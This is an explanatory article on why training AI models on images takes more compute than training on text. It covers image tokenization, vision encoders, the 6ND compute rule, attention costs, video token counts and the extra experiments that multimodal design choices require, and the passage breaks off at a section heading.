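# Why training AI models on images costs more than training on text

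## How text and images enter a model, and how training compute is counted

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the network processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts well what comes next. Many current models also accept images, such as photographs, charts and scanned pages, which they learn to do from captioned pictures and illustrated documents in the training data. This raises the cost of training in two ways. A picture takes up as much of the model's input as several paragraphs of text, sometimes several pages. Text and images also train the same parameters, so an adjustment that helps with one can hurt the other, and developers have to run more experiments to find a good training method.

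### Predicting the next token

Before text reaches the model, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which can be short words, pieces of longer words, or punctuation marks. The model has a table with one row for each possible token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a table of 50,257 rows. Each row is a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model looks up each token's row to get numbers it can calculate with.

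The vectors then pass through a stack of layers called a transformer. Each layer has an attention step, in which every token draws information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each token separately. The model then assigns each entry in its table a probability of being the next token. In text, a token may draw only on the tokens before it, because otherwise the model could copy the token it is meant to predict.

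The loss measures how wrong those predictions are, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and it does the same for every other target token using the words before it. The cross-entropy loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. If the model gave "really" a probability of 0.10, "like" 0.50 and "chocolate" 0.05, the negative logarithms would be 2.30, 0.69 and 3.00, and the loss would be about 2.0.

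Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 7.4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among about seven tokens. Loss and perplexity can each be calculated from the other, so papers use them interchangeably. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes using either one as a common measure for comparing developers' progress. Raschka points out that neither measures whether a model can do a task. A loss on web text is also not comparable with a loss on image captions, because captions are a different and often more predictable kind of writing.

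### From pixels to tokens

An image is usually cut into square patches, each of which becomes one token. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels, cut into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, has 16 patches along each side and so becomes 256 tokens. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, train at this setting, then double the resolution to 448 × 448 when they prepare their models for testing, because reading charts and small print takes fine detail. Doubling the resolution quadruples the count to 1,024 tokens. Larger patches produce fewer tokens. With the 32 × 32 patches that Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, the same 224-pixel picture would become only 49 tokens, each covering about five times as many pixels.

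A patch of 14 × 14 pixels with three colour values per pixel is a list of 588 numbers. The main network, or backbone, needs a vector of the same width as its text vectors. Developers convert the list into such a vector in two ways.

Images commonly enter a model through a vision encoder, a separate network that processes the patches before they reach the backbone. The encoder in Brown and colleagues' experiments has 27 transformer layers and 0.4 billion parameters. A vision encoder exchanges information between an image's patches, so its output for each patch also reflects the patch's surroundings. A final matrix converts the output to the backbone's width. Developers often take an encoder already trained on another task, such as matching pictures to captions, and either freeze its parameters or continue to update them. They can also start the encoder from random values and train it along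 with everything else.

The second route drops the encoder. A single matrix converts the 588 numbers of each patch into a vector of the backbone's width, and the backbone's own layers have to learn the rest of the visual processing. For a backbone of width 2,048, that matrix has about 1.2 million parameters, compared with the encoder's 400 million. Researchers call such models encoder-free, and they disagree about whether an encoder is worth including.

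Either way, the backbone receives one sequence of image and text vectors. Brown and colleagues place each image before its caption. Image tokens attend to one another in both directions, because an image has no reading order, while each caption token attends to the image and the caption so far.

### Which tokens have a loss

Image tokens in this scheme are continuous vectors with no row in the table, so "predict the next token" has no direct meaning for them. Many models therefore compute the loss on text tokens alone, which *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes as the standard setup for models trained on text and images from scratch. The model still learns from the images. When it mispredicts a word in a caption, training traces the error back through the image tokens used in the prediction and adjusts the parameters that processed them, including those in the encoder or the patch matrix.

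A model that also generates images needs a loss on the images themselves. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the next-token loss for text and adds a second loss, called flow matching, for images. Training blends the vectors that represent an image with random noise in a random proportion. The model sees the blend and predicts the difference between the clean vectors and the noise, which is the direction to move in to recover the picture. The image loss is the squared error of that prediction, and it has three times the weight of the text loss when the two are added. Other models, including Chameleon and Emu3.5, convert images into discrete codes (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*). These codes do have rows in a table, and the model can predict them as it predicts words.

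### Two meanings of "early fusion"

Whichever route they use, developers also choose when images enter training. They can train on text and images together from the start, which is called joint pre-training, or train a language model on text first and add vision later. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues train models with and without an encoder from scratch on mixed data, and they also start an encoder-free model from a language model already trained on text.

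The literature uses "early fusion" both for an architecture and for when images enter training. Shukor and colleagues use it for an architecture in which text and image tokens enter the first layer of one network together, and only the patch matrix is specific to images. Their "late fusion" models have an encoder but also see images from the first training step. An and colleagues also define early fusion by the absence of separate encoders. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), the term means that vision is part of training from the beginning, and *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) uses it for training on text and images together from scratch.

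The two usages of "early fusion" can classify the same model differently. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* cites Kimi K2.5, a large Chinese model, as an example of early fusion, while An and colleagues call it "mid-fusion" because its images pass through an encoder. A claim that early fusion saves compute could therefore refer to leaving out the encoder or to the training schedule, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. "Native" is also ambiguous. Shukor and colleagues use it for a model trained on everything from scratch, while An and colleagues use it for a property of the architecture. The terms "encoder-free" and "joint pre-training" avoid the confusion.

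### Counting the arithmetic

Researchers measure training compute in FLOPs, which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. Almost all use a rule of thumb from Kaplan and colleagues that total compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

C = 6ND

The six comes from following one token through one layer. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for Earth observation, sets out the steps for a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of n parameters:

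1. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. That is 2n operations.
2. In the backward pass, which works out how to improve the parameters, the computer first calculates how the loss would change if the layer's input changed. The layer before it needs this result. Another 2n.
3. The computer then calculates how the loss would change if each of the layer's own parameters changed, which is what the update requires. A further 2n.

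Each token takes 2n FLOPs in the forward pass and 4n in the backward pass, or 6n in total. Adding up all layers and all tokens gives 6ND. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, applies this formula to a model with 174.6 billion parameters (N) and 300 billion training tokens (D) and gets 3.14 × 10²³ FLOPs.

D counts every token the model processes, whether or not it has a loss. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation* (2026), a study of small language models, states this convention for text. Prompt tokens count even where only the answer has a loss, and a token that the model reads twice counts twice. By the same logic, an image token in the backbone takes as much compute as a text token, because the model runs it forward through every layer and propagates the caption's error back through it.

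The largest omission from the 6N rule is the part of attention that compares tokens with one another, which takes more operations per token as the sequence gets longer. *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-generation model, gives the number as 6SdL operations per token, for a sequence of S tokens, vectors of width d and L layers. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a standard transformer has 12Ld² parameters, so the omitted operations equal S/(12d) of the 6N that the rule counts. For a width of 2,048, that is 4% at 1,024 tokens and 17% at 4,096. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore these operations at their sequence lengths, but images lengthen sequences, so the omission matters more for models that process many images.

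A second source of discrepancy is which parameters N includes. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that Kaplan and colleagues leave out the token table, while the later Chinchilla study of how to size language models counts all parameters. The difference is visible in small models. Brown and colleagues' smaller backbone has 1.7 billion parameters, or 1.4 billion without the table, so 6N gives 10.2 or 8.4 billion FLOPs per token. They count 11.7 billion by adding up the individual matrix multiplications. The 6N rule is accurate enough to compare designs that differ by large factors, but not designs that differ by 10%.

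### The encoder's share

With a vision encoder, image tokens pass through two networks, and the bill has two terms. Shukor and colleagues write it as

C = 6(NᵥDᵥ + ND)

where Nᵥ is the number of parameters in the encoder, Dᵥ the number of image tokens it processes, N the parameters of the backbone, and D all tokens in the backbone, images included. With Brown and colleagues' sizes, an encoder of 0.4 billion parameters and a backbone of 1.4 billion outside the table, a text token costs 8.4 billion FLOPs and an image token 10.8 billion, 29% more. Behind a backbone ten times the size, the same encoder would add about 3%. In an encoder-free model the patch matrix adds less than a tenth of a percent, and the formula shrinks back to 6ND.

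Freezing the encoder reduces training compute because its parameters no longer change, so training skips its backward pass. The factor for the encoder's term falls from six to two, so Brown and colleagues count a frozen encoder at one third of its normal training compute. The image tokens still require the full amount of compute in the backbone, which for most models is the larger part of the total.

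### Active parameters

Many large models have far more parameters than they use to process any one token. In a mixture of experts, each layer has many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Developers can increase the model's capacity by adding experts without increasing the arithmetic per token.

For such models, N in the formula is the number of active parameters, those that process a given token. An and colleagues list Kimi K2.5 as having about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Training it takes roughly 190 billion FLOPs per token. A dense model of the same total size, in which every token uses every parameter, would take about 6 trillion. The machines still have to hold the inactive parameters in memory, but C does not include them.

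In a mixture-of-experts model, the router can learn to send image tokens and text tokens to different experts, or developers can fix the split in advance. Tong and colleagues' default model has separate feed-forward networks for text and images in every layer, so it has 2.3 billion parameters, but each token uses 1.5 billion of them.

### Lifetime compute

A finished model is often the product of several training runs. Someone trained the encoder, someone trained the language model on text, and a third run joined them. A comparison that counts only the last run favours whichever design did most of its learning earlier. Brown and colleagues propose to count lifetime compute instead, the sum of C over every training stage that produced the model:

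lifetime compute = C(encoder training) + C(text-only training) + C(joint training)

A stage that did not take place adds zero to the compute total. The total also excludes the final instruction tuning, a short stage that teaches a model to answer questions, because every model in the comparison receives the same one.

The earlier stages can use a lot of compute. SigLIP 2, an encoder that many developers reuse, trained on 40 billion pairs of images and text, which Brown and colleagues convert to 10 trillion image tokens. For the version with about 0.4 billion parameters, the 6ND formula gives 2.4 × 10²² FLOPs for the image side of training, close to the largest budget in their study, 2.9 × 10²².

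Whether to count the compute used to train SigLIP 2 depends on the question. A developer who can download SigLIP 2 doesn't have to train it, and Brown and colleagues run a second comparison that leaves that compute out. A laboratory that has to train all the parts itself, or a researcher who wants to know which design learns more from the same amount of compute, needs the total.

To make compute budgets easier to grasp, Brown and colleagues also convert them into token-equivalents, the number of text tokens a text-only model of the same size could train on with the same compute. Their smaller backbone uses 11.7 billion FLOPs per token, so a budget of 2.34 × 10²¹ FLOPs is equivalent to 200 billion text tokens. A model that uses part of that budget for an encoder processes fewer tokens. Two runs with equal FLOPs can occupy the same machines for different numbers of hours, because Brown and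 colleagues' count excludes communication between processors, preparation of input data and recalculation of intermediate results to save memory.

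## How much compute images add when nothing is done to reduce it

Under the 6ND rule, a token in the backbone takes the same amount of compute whether it represents text or part of an image. How much compute images add therefore depends mostly on the number of image tokens relative to text tokens.

### Tokens per picture

When a model cuts a picture into square patches, the count is

image tokens = (height × width) ÷ (patch area × merging factor)

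Height and width are in pixels. The merging factor is the number of neighbouring patches that the model combines into one token before the backbone (1 if it combines none). A picture of 336 × 336 pixels with 14 × 14 patches and no merging gives 112,896 ÷ 196 = 576 tokens. If a side does not divide evenly by the patch size, some models resize the picture and others round up, adding a row of patches to cover the leftover strip. Most models also add a few tokens to mark where the picture begins and ends. The multilingual text and image encoder described in *NeoMME* (2026) also adds markers between the rows of patches.

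The number of tokens grows in proportion to the image's area, so small increases in resolution add a lot of compute. Hugging Face's *Demystifying Multimodal Learning* (2026) calculates that going from 336 to 1,024 pixels a side produces almost ten times as many tokens.

Early open models avoided the problem by resizing every picture to one shape. *LRCP* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaVA-v1.5, a widely used research model, turns any picture into 576 tokens. A scanned contract gets as many tokens as a photograph of a cat, and models built this way do poorly at reading text and finding small objects. Its successor, LLaVA-NeXT, cuts a large picture into crops, encodes each crop at full size, and adds a shrunken copy of the whole picture. With a two-by-two grid, the four crops and the copy take 576 tokens each, or 2,880 in total, which is the count in *LRCP*'s tests.

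Commercial models now accept much larger inputs. Claude uses one token for every 28 × 28 pixels, up to 4,784 tokens per image in recent models and 1,568 in older ones, according to Anthropic's *Vision* guide. OpenAI divides an image into patches of 32 × 32 pixels, and GPT-6 Astra accepts up to 30,000 of them. Gemini 4 instead has a token budget for each image, which is about 1,120 tokens by default and 2,240 at most, according to Google's *Media resolution*.

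| Picture | Pixels per image token | Image tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 14 × 14 | 256 |
| 336 × 336 (LLaVA-v1.5) | 14 × 14 | 576 |
| 448 × 448 | 14 × 14 | 1,024 |
| 896 × 896 (Gemma 3) | 56 × 56, after merging | 256 |
| Screenshot, 1,920 × 1,080 (Claude) | 28 × 28 | 2,691 |
| Screenshot, 1,920 × 1,080 (GPT-6 Astra) | 32 × 32 | 2,040 |
| Screenshot, 3,840 × 2,160 (Claude) | 28 × 28, after shrinking | 4,784 |
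| Screenshot, 3,840 × 2,160 (GPT-6 Astra) | 32 × 32 | 8,160 |
| Scanned page, 1,500 × 2,000 (Claude) | 28 × 28 | 3,888 |
| Image at the default setting (Gemini 4) | varies | 1,120 |
| PDF page at the default setting (Gemini 4) | varies | 560 |

The GPT-6 Astra rows give the number of patches, and OpenAI bills 1.2 tokens for each patch. All the commercial figures apply to images that customers send to a finished model. A developer may train on smaller images, as Brown and colleagues did when they trained at 224 pixels and tested at 448, so the lower rows are a guide to how much compute training at high resolution would take, not a record of how much these companies used.

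A printed page of 500 words is roughly 650 tokens as text. A 1,500 × 2,000 pixel scan of the same page, which also captures its layout, takes Claude 3,888 tokens, about six times as many.

### Video

Google's Gemini models sample a video at one frame per second unless the user chooses another rate. At 256 tokens a frame, an hour comes to

256 × 3,600 = 921,600 tokens

Google's published numbers for video are close to this. A frame takes 258 tokens, the soundtrack takes 32 tokens a second, and with timestamps the total is about 300 tokens a second, or a little over a million an hour. A Gemini model with room for a million tokens can therefore process up to an hour of video, or up to three hours at 66 tokens a frame. For Gemini 3 and 4, *Media resolution* gives 70 tokens a frame as the default and 280 as the high setting. Google recommends the high setting only when the model has to read dense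 text or make out small details.

Someone who talks for an hour at 150 words a minute produces about 12,000 tokens of transcript, and the frames from an hour of video produce more than 75 times as many. Wu and colleagues trained their models on 250 billion text tokens, the same number that 271,000 hours, or 31 years, of video would produce. These counts include only one frame a second. A film has 24, and keeping them all would raise the count to 22 million tokens an hour.

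### One billion captioned pictures

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 billion active parameters on one billion pictures, each with a caption of 50 tokens. Each token costs 6 × 3 × 10⁹, or 18 billion FLOPs. The captions alone are 50 billion tokens:

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (50 × 10⁹) = 9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs

With 256 image tokens for each picture, every example has 306 tokens and the total is

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (306 × 10⁹) = 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs

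That is about 6 times the compute for the captions alone. With 1,024 image tokens, each example has 1,074 tokens, and the total rises to 1.9 × 10²² FLOPs, about 21 times the compute for the captions. Training this model on an hour of video at one frame a second takes 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, about as much as training it on 3,000 captioned images at the lower resolution.

The size of the model cancels out of the comparison. If a picture becomes V tokens and its caption has T, images multiply the cost of the captions by

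1 + V/T

The multiple is high here because the captions are short. With 200-token captions, 256-token images would multiply compute by only 2.3. Total compute would still rise from 5.5 × 10²¹ to 8.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, because the images would use the same 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and there would be four times as much text to process. A developer therefore can't infer much about total compute from the multiple without knowing the caption length.

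A billion images is also a modest number, since the encoder SigLIP 2 was trained on 40 billion image-text pairs. Training the 3-billion-parameter backbone on that many pairs, each with 256 image tokens and a 50-token caption, would take 2.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, about 70% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

When a model computes the loss on text alone, the image positions have no loss of their own, and they make up 84% of each example at 256 image tokens and 95% at 1,024. In a text document, nearly every token gives the model a prediction to learn from. A captioned picture with 256 image tokens gives it 50 predictions for 306 tokens processed, so each prediction takes 110 billion FLOPs instead of 18 billion. At the image positions, the model can skip the final multiplication by the token table, which turns a vector into probabilities. For a width of 2,048 and a table of 50,257 rows, this saves about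 0.6 billion FLOPs per image token, or 3%.

The compute spent on those positions helps the model predict the caption, because the image tokens supply context. *More Than Seeing* measures how much that context helps by training each model twice on the same data. The second run replaces every image vector with one fixed padding vector, which keeps the sequence length, and therefore the number of FLOPs, the same. Without the pictures, the loss on the text in image-text examples was 3.4% higher at the smallest compute budget and 8.1% higher at the largest. The gap grew overall as compute rose, though not at every step. The study's largest budget for image-text data, 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, is about a twentieth of the compute in the example above.

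### Adding the encoder

The amounts above are for an encoder-free model, and a separate vision encoder adds more compute. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) puts the encoder in Gemma 3, an open model from Google, at about 417 million parameters. An encoder of that size adds 2.5 billion FLOPs per patch if the developer trains it together with the backbone, or a third of that if the developer freezes it.

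| Image tokens per picture | Backbone, with captions | Encoder, if trained | Encoder, if frozen | Total with trained encoder, relative to captions alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 5.5 × 10²¹ | 0.6 × 10²¹ | 0.2 × 10²¹ | 6.8 |
| 576 | 11.3 × 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 0.5 × 10²¹ | 14.1 |
| 1,024 | 19.3 × 10²¹ | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 0.9 × 10²¹ | 24.3 |

In all three rows a trained encoder adds 12% or 13% to the backbone's bill and a frozen one about 4%.

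These proportions hold only if every patch that enters the encoder also enters the backbone as a token, which is not the case in Gemma 3. It resizes each picture to 896 × 896 pixels, runs all 4,096 patches through the encoder, and then averages each block of 4 × 4 patches into one token, so that 256 tokens reach the backbone. For a billion pictures, the backbone again takes 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, but the encoder processes sixteen times as many patches as the backbone does tokens. The encoder takes 1.0 × 10²² FLOPs if the developer trains it, nearly twice as much as the backbone, and 3.4 × 10²¹ if it stays frozen. Merging patches is one of the main ways to save compute in the backbone, but it saves none in the encoder when it happens after the encoder has finished, so counting only the backbone's tokens leaves out the encoder's compute.

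### Images within a whole training run

Few developers train on captioned images alone. Wu and colleagues add 75 billion tokens of image-text data to 250 billion tokens of ordinary text. Under C = 6ND, compute is proportional to the number of tokens, so this adds 75/250, or 30%. For their largest model, which has 3 billion active parameters, compute rises from 4.5 × 10²¹ to 5.85 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

The 75 billion tokens include captions and the text of illustrated web documents as well as image patches. They add 30% to the 250 billion text tokens and make up 23% of the whole corpus of 325 billion. The 30% increase applies only if the developer keeps all the text and finds the extra compute. With a fixed budget of 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs and the same mixture, the model would train on 192 billion text tokens instead of 250 billion.

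The compute that images add depends on how many there are and how many tokens the model uses for each. If all 75 billion tokens were pairs of a 256-token picture and a 50-token caption, they would contain 245 million pictures. At 1,024 tokens a picture, they would contain only 70 million. Keeping all 245 million at the higher resolution would take 263 billion tokens, and images would then add 105% to the compute of the text-only run instead of 30%. One billion pictures at 256 tokens each, the earlier example, would add 122%.

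### Does the cost grow with the square of the number of image tokens?

The arithmetic above assumes that compute grows linearly with the number of tokens, so twice the tokens takes twice the compute. Papers on compressing images often describe the growth as quadratic. In *Hybrid Token Compression for Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe a method that compresses an image's 576 tokens into one. They calculate a theoretical speed-up of 576², or about 330,000 times, in the attention computation, based on its quadratic growth.

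The comparisons between tokens do grow with the square, since a sequence of T tokens has about T² of them. The question is how large a part of the bill they are. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from an online textbook on training large models, works out the training cost of one layer of width d:

- comparisons between tokens: 12T²d FLOPs
- all other multiplications: 96Td² FLOPs

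The 12 arises because each pair of tokens takes about 4d operations in the forward pass, and training triples that. The 96 is six operations for each of the layer's 16d² parameters. Dividing the first line by the second gives

comparisons ÷ everything else = T/(8d)

This is larger than the S/(12d) given earlier for a text model. The two figures differ because the textbook counts comparisons in both directions, while a text token needs only those with earlier tokens, and because the textbook assumes a layer with more parameters.

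Zhang and colleagues use a language model of width 4,096. For 576 tokens the formula gives 576/32,768, or 1.8%, so removing every comparison among the image tokens would save less than 2% of the layer's compute. Their method saves much more than that because the rest of the layer has fewer tokens to process, and that saving is proportional to the number of tokens removed. With a question of 50 text tokens, the sequence shrinks from 626 tokens to 51, and the total compute falls about 12-fold. The number of comparisons falls only 151-fold, because the text tokens are still compared with one another. The figure of 330,000 leaves out the text.

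The saving also comes mainly when the model is used after training. An attention mask, a rule about which tokens may draw on which others, allows the text to draw only on the compressed token. During training, the model still has to process the 576 patch tokens, plus four tokens of another kind, to produce that compressed token.

The case for compute growing with the square of the number of image tokens is even weaker in pre-training, because developers pack examples end to end into sequences of a fixed length. Wu and colleagues use 2,048 sequences of 4,096 tokens in each training step. Each token is compared with the rest of its sequence, regardless of how many of the other tokens come from images. If every picture becomes four times as many tokens, the developer fills more sequences of the same length, and compute rises in proportion to the number of sequences.

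The fixed amount of compute that the 6N rule omits can be large. Their largest model has 48 layers, and its comparisons use vectors of 4,096 numbers, twice the width of the backbone. If each token attends only to earlier ones, the comparisons add about 4.8 billion FLOPs per token, or 27%, to the 18 billion that the rule counts. The addition applies to text and images alike, so the billion pictures still take about 6 times as much compute as their captions at 256 tokens per picture and about 21 times as much at 1,024.

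Some models, such as *NeoMME*, block attention between the examples packed into one sequence. If the software also skips the blocked comparisons, the number of comparisons grows with the square of each example's length. For a backbone of width 2,048, the comparisons add 2% to the compute for an example of 306 tokens and 7% for one of 1,074. The longer example has 3.5 times as many tokens and takes 3.7 times as much compute.

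The word "quadratic" also causes confusion. Hugging Face uses "quadratic growth" for models that keep pictures at their original size, meaning that the number of tokens grows with the square of a picture's side. Doubling the side therefore gives four times as many tokens and raises the compute about fourfold. The compute would rise sixteenfold only if comparisons between tokens dominated it.

The quadratic growth in comparisons need not exhaust the processors' memory, although Zhang and colleagues warn that it does. How To Scale Your Model explains that Flash Attention works through the comparisons in blocks and keeps only running totals, so the machine never stores the full grid of T² scores. The intermediate results needed for the backward pass do fill the memory, and they grow in proportion to the number of tokens. For a model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192, the textbook estimates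 that saving all of these results for a batch of 4 million tokens would take 84 terabytes. That is about 21 megabytes per token, or about 21 gigabytes for a picture of 1,024 tokens. Developers save less than this and recompute the rest.

### Where the square does matter

The comparisons take as much compute as everything else when T reaches 8d, which is about 65,000 tokens for a model of width 8,192 and about 16,000 for one of width 2,048. Captioned photographs are far shorter than this, but long video processed as one sequence can exceed these lengths. At 256 tokens a second, video reaches the threshold after a little over four minutes for the wider model and 64 seconds for the narrower one. If the wider model attends across a full hour, or 921,600 tokens, the comparisons take 14 times as much compute as everything else, and the linear estimate is too low by a factor of 15. Cutting the hour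 into four-minute clips reduces that factor to about 2, but the model can no longer connect the beginning of the video with the end.

A 3,840 × 2,160 screenshot becomes 8,160 patches in GPT-6 Astra, too many to fit into one of Wu and colleagues' 4,096-token sequences. A developer has to either shrink such a picture or lengthen the sequences, and longer sequences increase the compute needed for every token in them, including text. When Wu and colleagues tested their models, they shrank pictures to at most 1,536 tokens each, or 512 when the prompt also contained worked examples that had pictures too.

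Attention compute also grows with the square of the number of patches inside the vision encoder. The encoder processes each picture as its own sequence, in which every patch attends to every other, and it is much narrower than a large backbone. A 417-million-parameter encoder with 27 layers, the depth of the one in Brown and colleagues' experiments, has a width of about 1,100. Comparing the patches with one another adds 4% to the compute estimated by the 6N rule at 256 patches, 15% at 1,024, and 60% at the 4,096 patches of an 896-pixel picture. Training the encoder on the billion pictures at that resolution would then take about 1.6 × 10²² FLOPs instead of 1.0 × 10²², three times as much as training the backbone that receives its 256 merged tokens per picture.

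## Why adding images multiplies the experiments

The arithmetic so far covers one training run whose settings the developer already knows. To find those settings, developers first train many smaller models and compare them, and each trial run uses 6ND FLOPs of its own. Images add choices that a text-only model does not have, so they increase the compute needed for these trials, separately from their effect on the final run.

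A study's trial runs can use more compute in total than its largest model. To choose the size and shape of their vision encoder, Brown and colleagues trained eight designs with their 1.7-billion-parameter backbone, at 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs each, and three with a 4-billion-parameter backbone, at 5.8 × 10²¹ each. These runs used 3.8 × 10²² FLOPs in total, about 30% more than the largest budget in their main comparisons. Tong and colleagues trained a grid of models that varied only the amounts of text and image data, from zero to 100 billion tokens of each. The grid used 2.5 trillion tokens in total, compared with about one trillion for each of their longest single runs.

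### The choices that images add

| Choice | Options that researchers have compared |
|---|---|
| Image share (captions included) | 0, 10, 30 or 50% of training sequences (Brown and colleagues) |
| Time of entry | From the first update, or after 25, 50 or 75% of training (Brown and colleagues) |
| Encoder | None, or one of several sizes, trained beforehand or from scratch (Brown and colleagues) |
| Resolution | 224, 640 or 768 pixels a side (Brown and colleagues) |
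| Data source | Web images with their original captions, the same images with machine-written captions, or stock photographs (Tong and colleagues) |
| Loss weight | Fixed, or adjusted at every step (Tong and colleagues) |
| Prediction target | The clean image vectors, or their difference from the noise (Tong and colleagues) |
| Learning rate of the vision parts | From 0.01 to 10 times the backbone's rate (Brown and colleagues) |

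Loss weight and prediction target matter only for models that also generate images. Tong and colleagues normally give the image loss three times the weight of the text loss, while Transfusion, the earlier model whose framework they adopt, gives it six times the weight. No single weight suits every model, because the size of the image loss depends on how the model represents images. Tong and colleagues therefore also tried weights that rescale both losses to a shared running average. With SigLIP 2 as the encoder, this raised the score on DPG-Bench, which tests how closely generated pictures follow detailed prompts, from 0.570 to 0.612, but slightly worsened text perplexity, from 15.06 to 15.36. With this method, the developer still has to choose a setting for the balance between images and text.

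The learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters, and the vision parts can have a different rate from the backbone. In one experiment, Brown and colleagues took a language model already trained on text, added an encoder that they had trained to match pictures with captions, and varied the learning rate of the vision parts alone. Average accuracy on 16 visual question answering tests was 38.8% at 0.3 times the backbone's rate, 43.5% at the same rate, 46.1% at three times and 42.9% at ten times. An encoder trained from scratch in the same setting got 48.6% at the backbone's rate and 49.4% at three times that rate. A developer who tried only the backbone's rate would have measured a gap of 5.1 points between the two encoders, compared with 3.3 points at three times that rate.

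### Choices that depend on one another

Developers can't always settle the choices one at a time, because the best option for one can depend on the others. Tong and colleagues found several such cases in their experiments.

They tested both prediction targets on two representations of images. One was the output of SigLIP 2, which mostly encodes what a picture shows. The other came from the autoencoder of FLUX.1, an image generator. An autoencoder compresses a picture into codes from which a decoder can rebuild it. With SigLIP 2, predicting the clean vectors gave better pictures than predicting the difference and hardly affected text. With FLUX.1, predicting the difference worked better, and predicting the clean vectors sharply raised text perplexity when the model had many small experts.

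The size of the experts is a choice in its own right. Tong and colleagues measure how finely a layer splits its experts by

G = 4 × (width of the backbone) ÷ (width of one expert)

At G = 1, their layer has 16 experts of width 8,192, and the router sends each token to one of them. At G = 16, it has 256 experts of width 512, and the router sends each token to 16. The number of active parameters stays at 1.5 billion, so finer experts give the router more combinations for the same compute. Splitting the experts more finely stopped helping images at G = 4 and language at G = 16. A developer who tuned G on images alone would have stopped at 4 and lost some language performance.

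They suggest that expert size and prediction target are linked because a small expert may have too few dimensions for the image vectors. Predicting clean images should be easier for it, because real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible vectors, while noise spreads through all of it. This fits the SigLIP 2 results but does not explain why the clean target harmed text with FLUX.1.

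Five values of G, two representations and two targets make 20 combinations. At 57 billion tokens each, they take about 10²² FLOPs in total, roughly the compute of one of the trillion-token runs. Tong and colleagues instead built their final design by changing one thing at a time and keeping whatever worked best. Their starting model, which shared all feed-forward networks between text and images, scored 0.45 on DPG-Bench. Separate networks for text and images raised the score to 0.47, SigLIP 2 to 0.57, a mixture of experts to 0.63, and the clean prediction target to 0.65. This sequence takes eight runs, while training every combination of the same options would take 32.

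The order of the tests can change the outcome. Tong and colleagues tested the prediction target last, after they had chosen SigLIP 2. If they had tested it earlier, on a model with FLUX.1's codes, predicting the difference would have worked better, and they might have kept it after switching to SigLIP 2, where it is the worse option.

Design choices also interact in models that only read images. Brown and colleagues replaced the patch matrix of an encoder-free model with a small four-layer network. On 224-pixel pictures, the network did no better than the matrix, so someone who tested it only at that resolution would have dropped it. But when it compressed 640-pixel pictures into the same 256 tokens, accuracy on questions about charts and written text was 24.0%, against 10.2% at the lower resolution. With twice the training compute, this model matched one with a full encoder, although the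 encoder read only 224-pixel pictures.

The benefit of machine-written captions also depends on the encoder's learning rate. They raised VQA accuracy over the original web captions by 0.8 points when the encoder learned at the backbone's rate, and by 2.7 points when it learned at a hundredth of that rate. Brown and colleagues trace their disagreement with Shukor and colleagues about whether encoders help to several settings, including this learning rate.

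### Sixty runs

Suppose a developer wants to compare five image shares, three times of entry and four encoder designs. Since the choices may interact, the safe method is to train every combination:

5 × 3 × 4 = 60 runs

At 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs each, the budget of many of the comparisons by Brown and colleagues, the 60 runs take

60 × (2.6 × 10²¹) = 1.6 × 10²³ FLOPs

This is half the compute of GPT-3 and five times that of the largest single run in Brown and colleagues' study. That run, part of a separate series on model size, trained a 6.4-billion-parameter backbone with 3.1 × 10²² FLOPs.

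Changing one choice at a time from a fixed starting point would take 1 + 4 + 2 + 3 = 10 runs, but it would miss the interactions between choices. Each added choice widens the gap between the two methods. Adding two resolutions and three learning rates for the encoder brings the full grid to 360 runs and 9.4 × 10²³ FLOPs, three times the compute of GPT-3, while changing one choice at a time would take 13 runs.

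Even the full grid may not produce a clear winner. Brown and colleagues compared eight encoder designs on the smaller backbone, and three scored within half a point of one another. The formula they fitted to their models' VQA scores is typically off by 0.9 points on a single run. Part of that error may come from the formula and part from chance differences between runs. Training each of the 60 combinations again from different random starting values would help separate the two, but it would double the compute.

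Scoring the models also takes compute. Before each VQA test, Brown and colleagues trained the model for three passes over about seven million questions and instructions, with each picture represented by 1,024 tokens. If every example contains one picture, the image tokens alone take about 2.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or 9% of a run of 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

### Why published models cannot settle the choices

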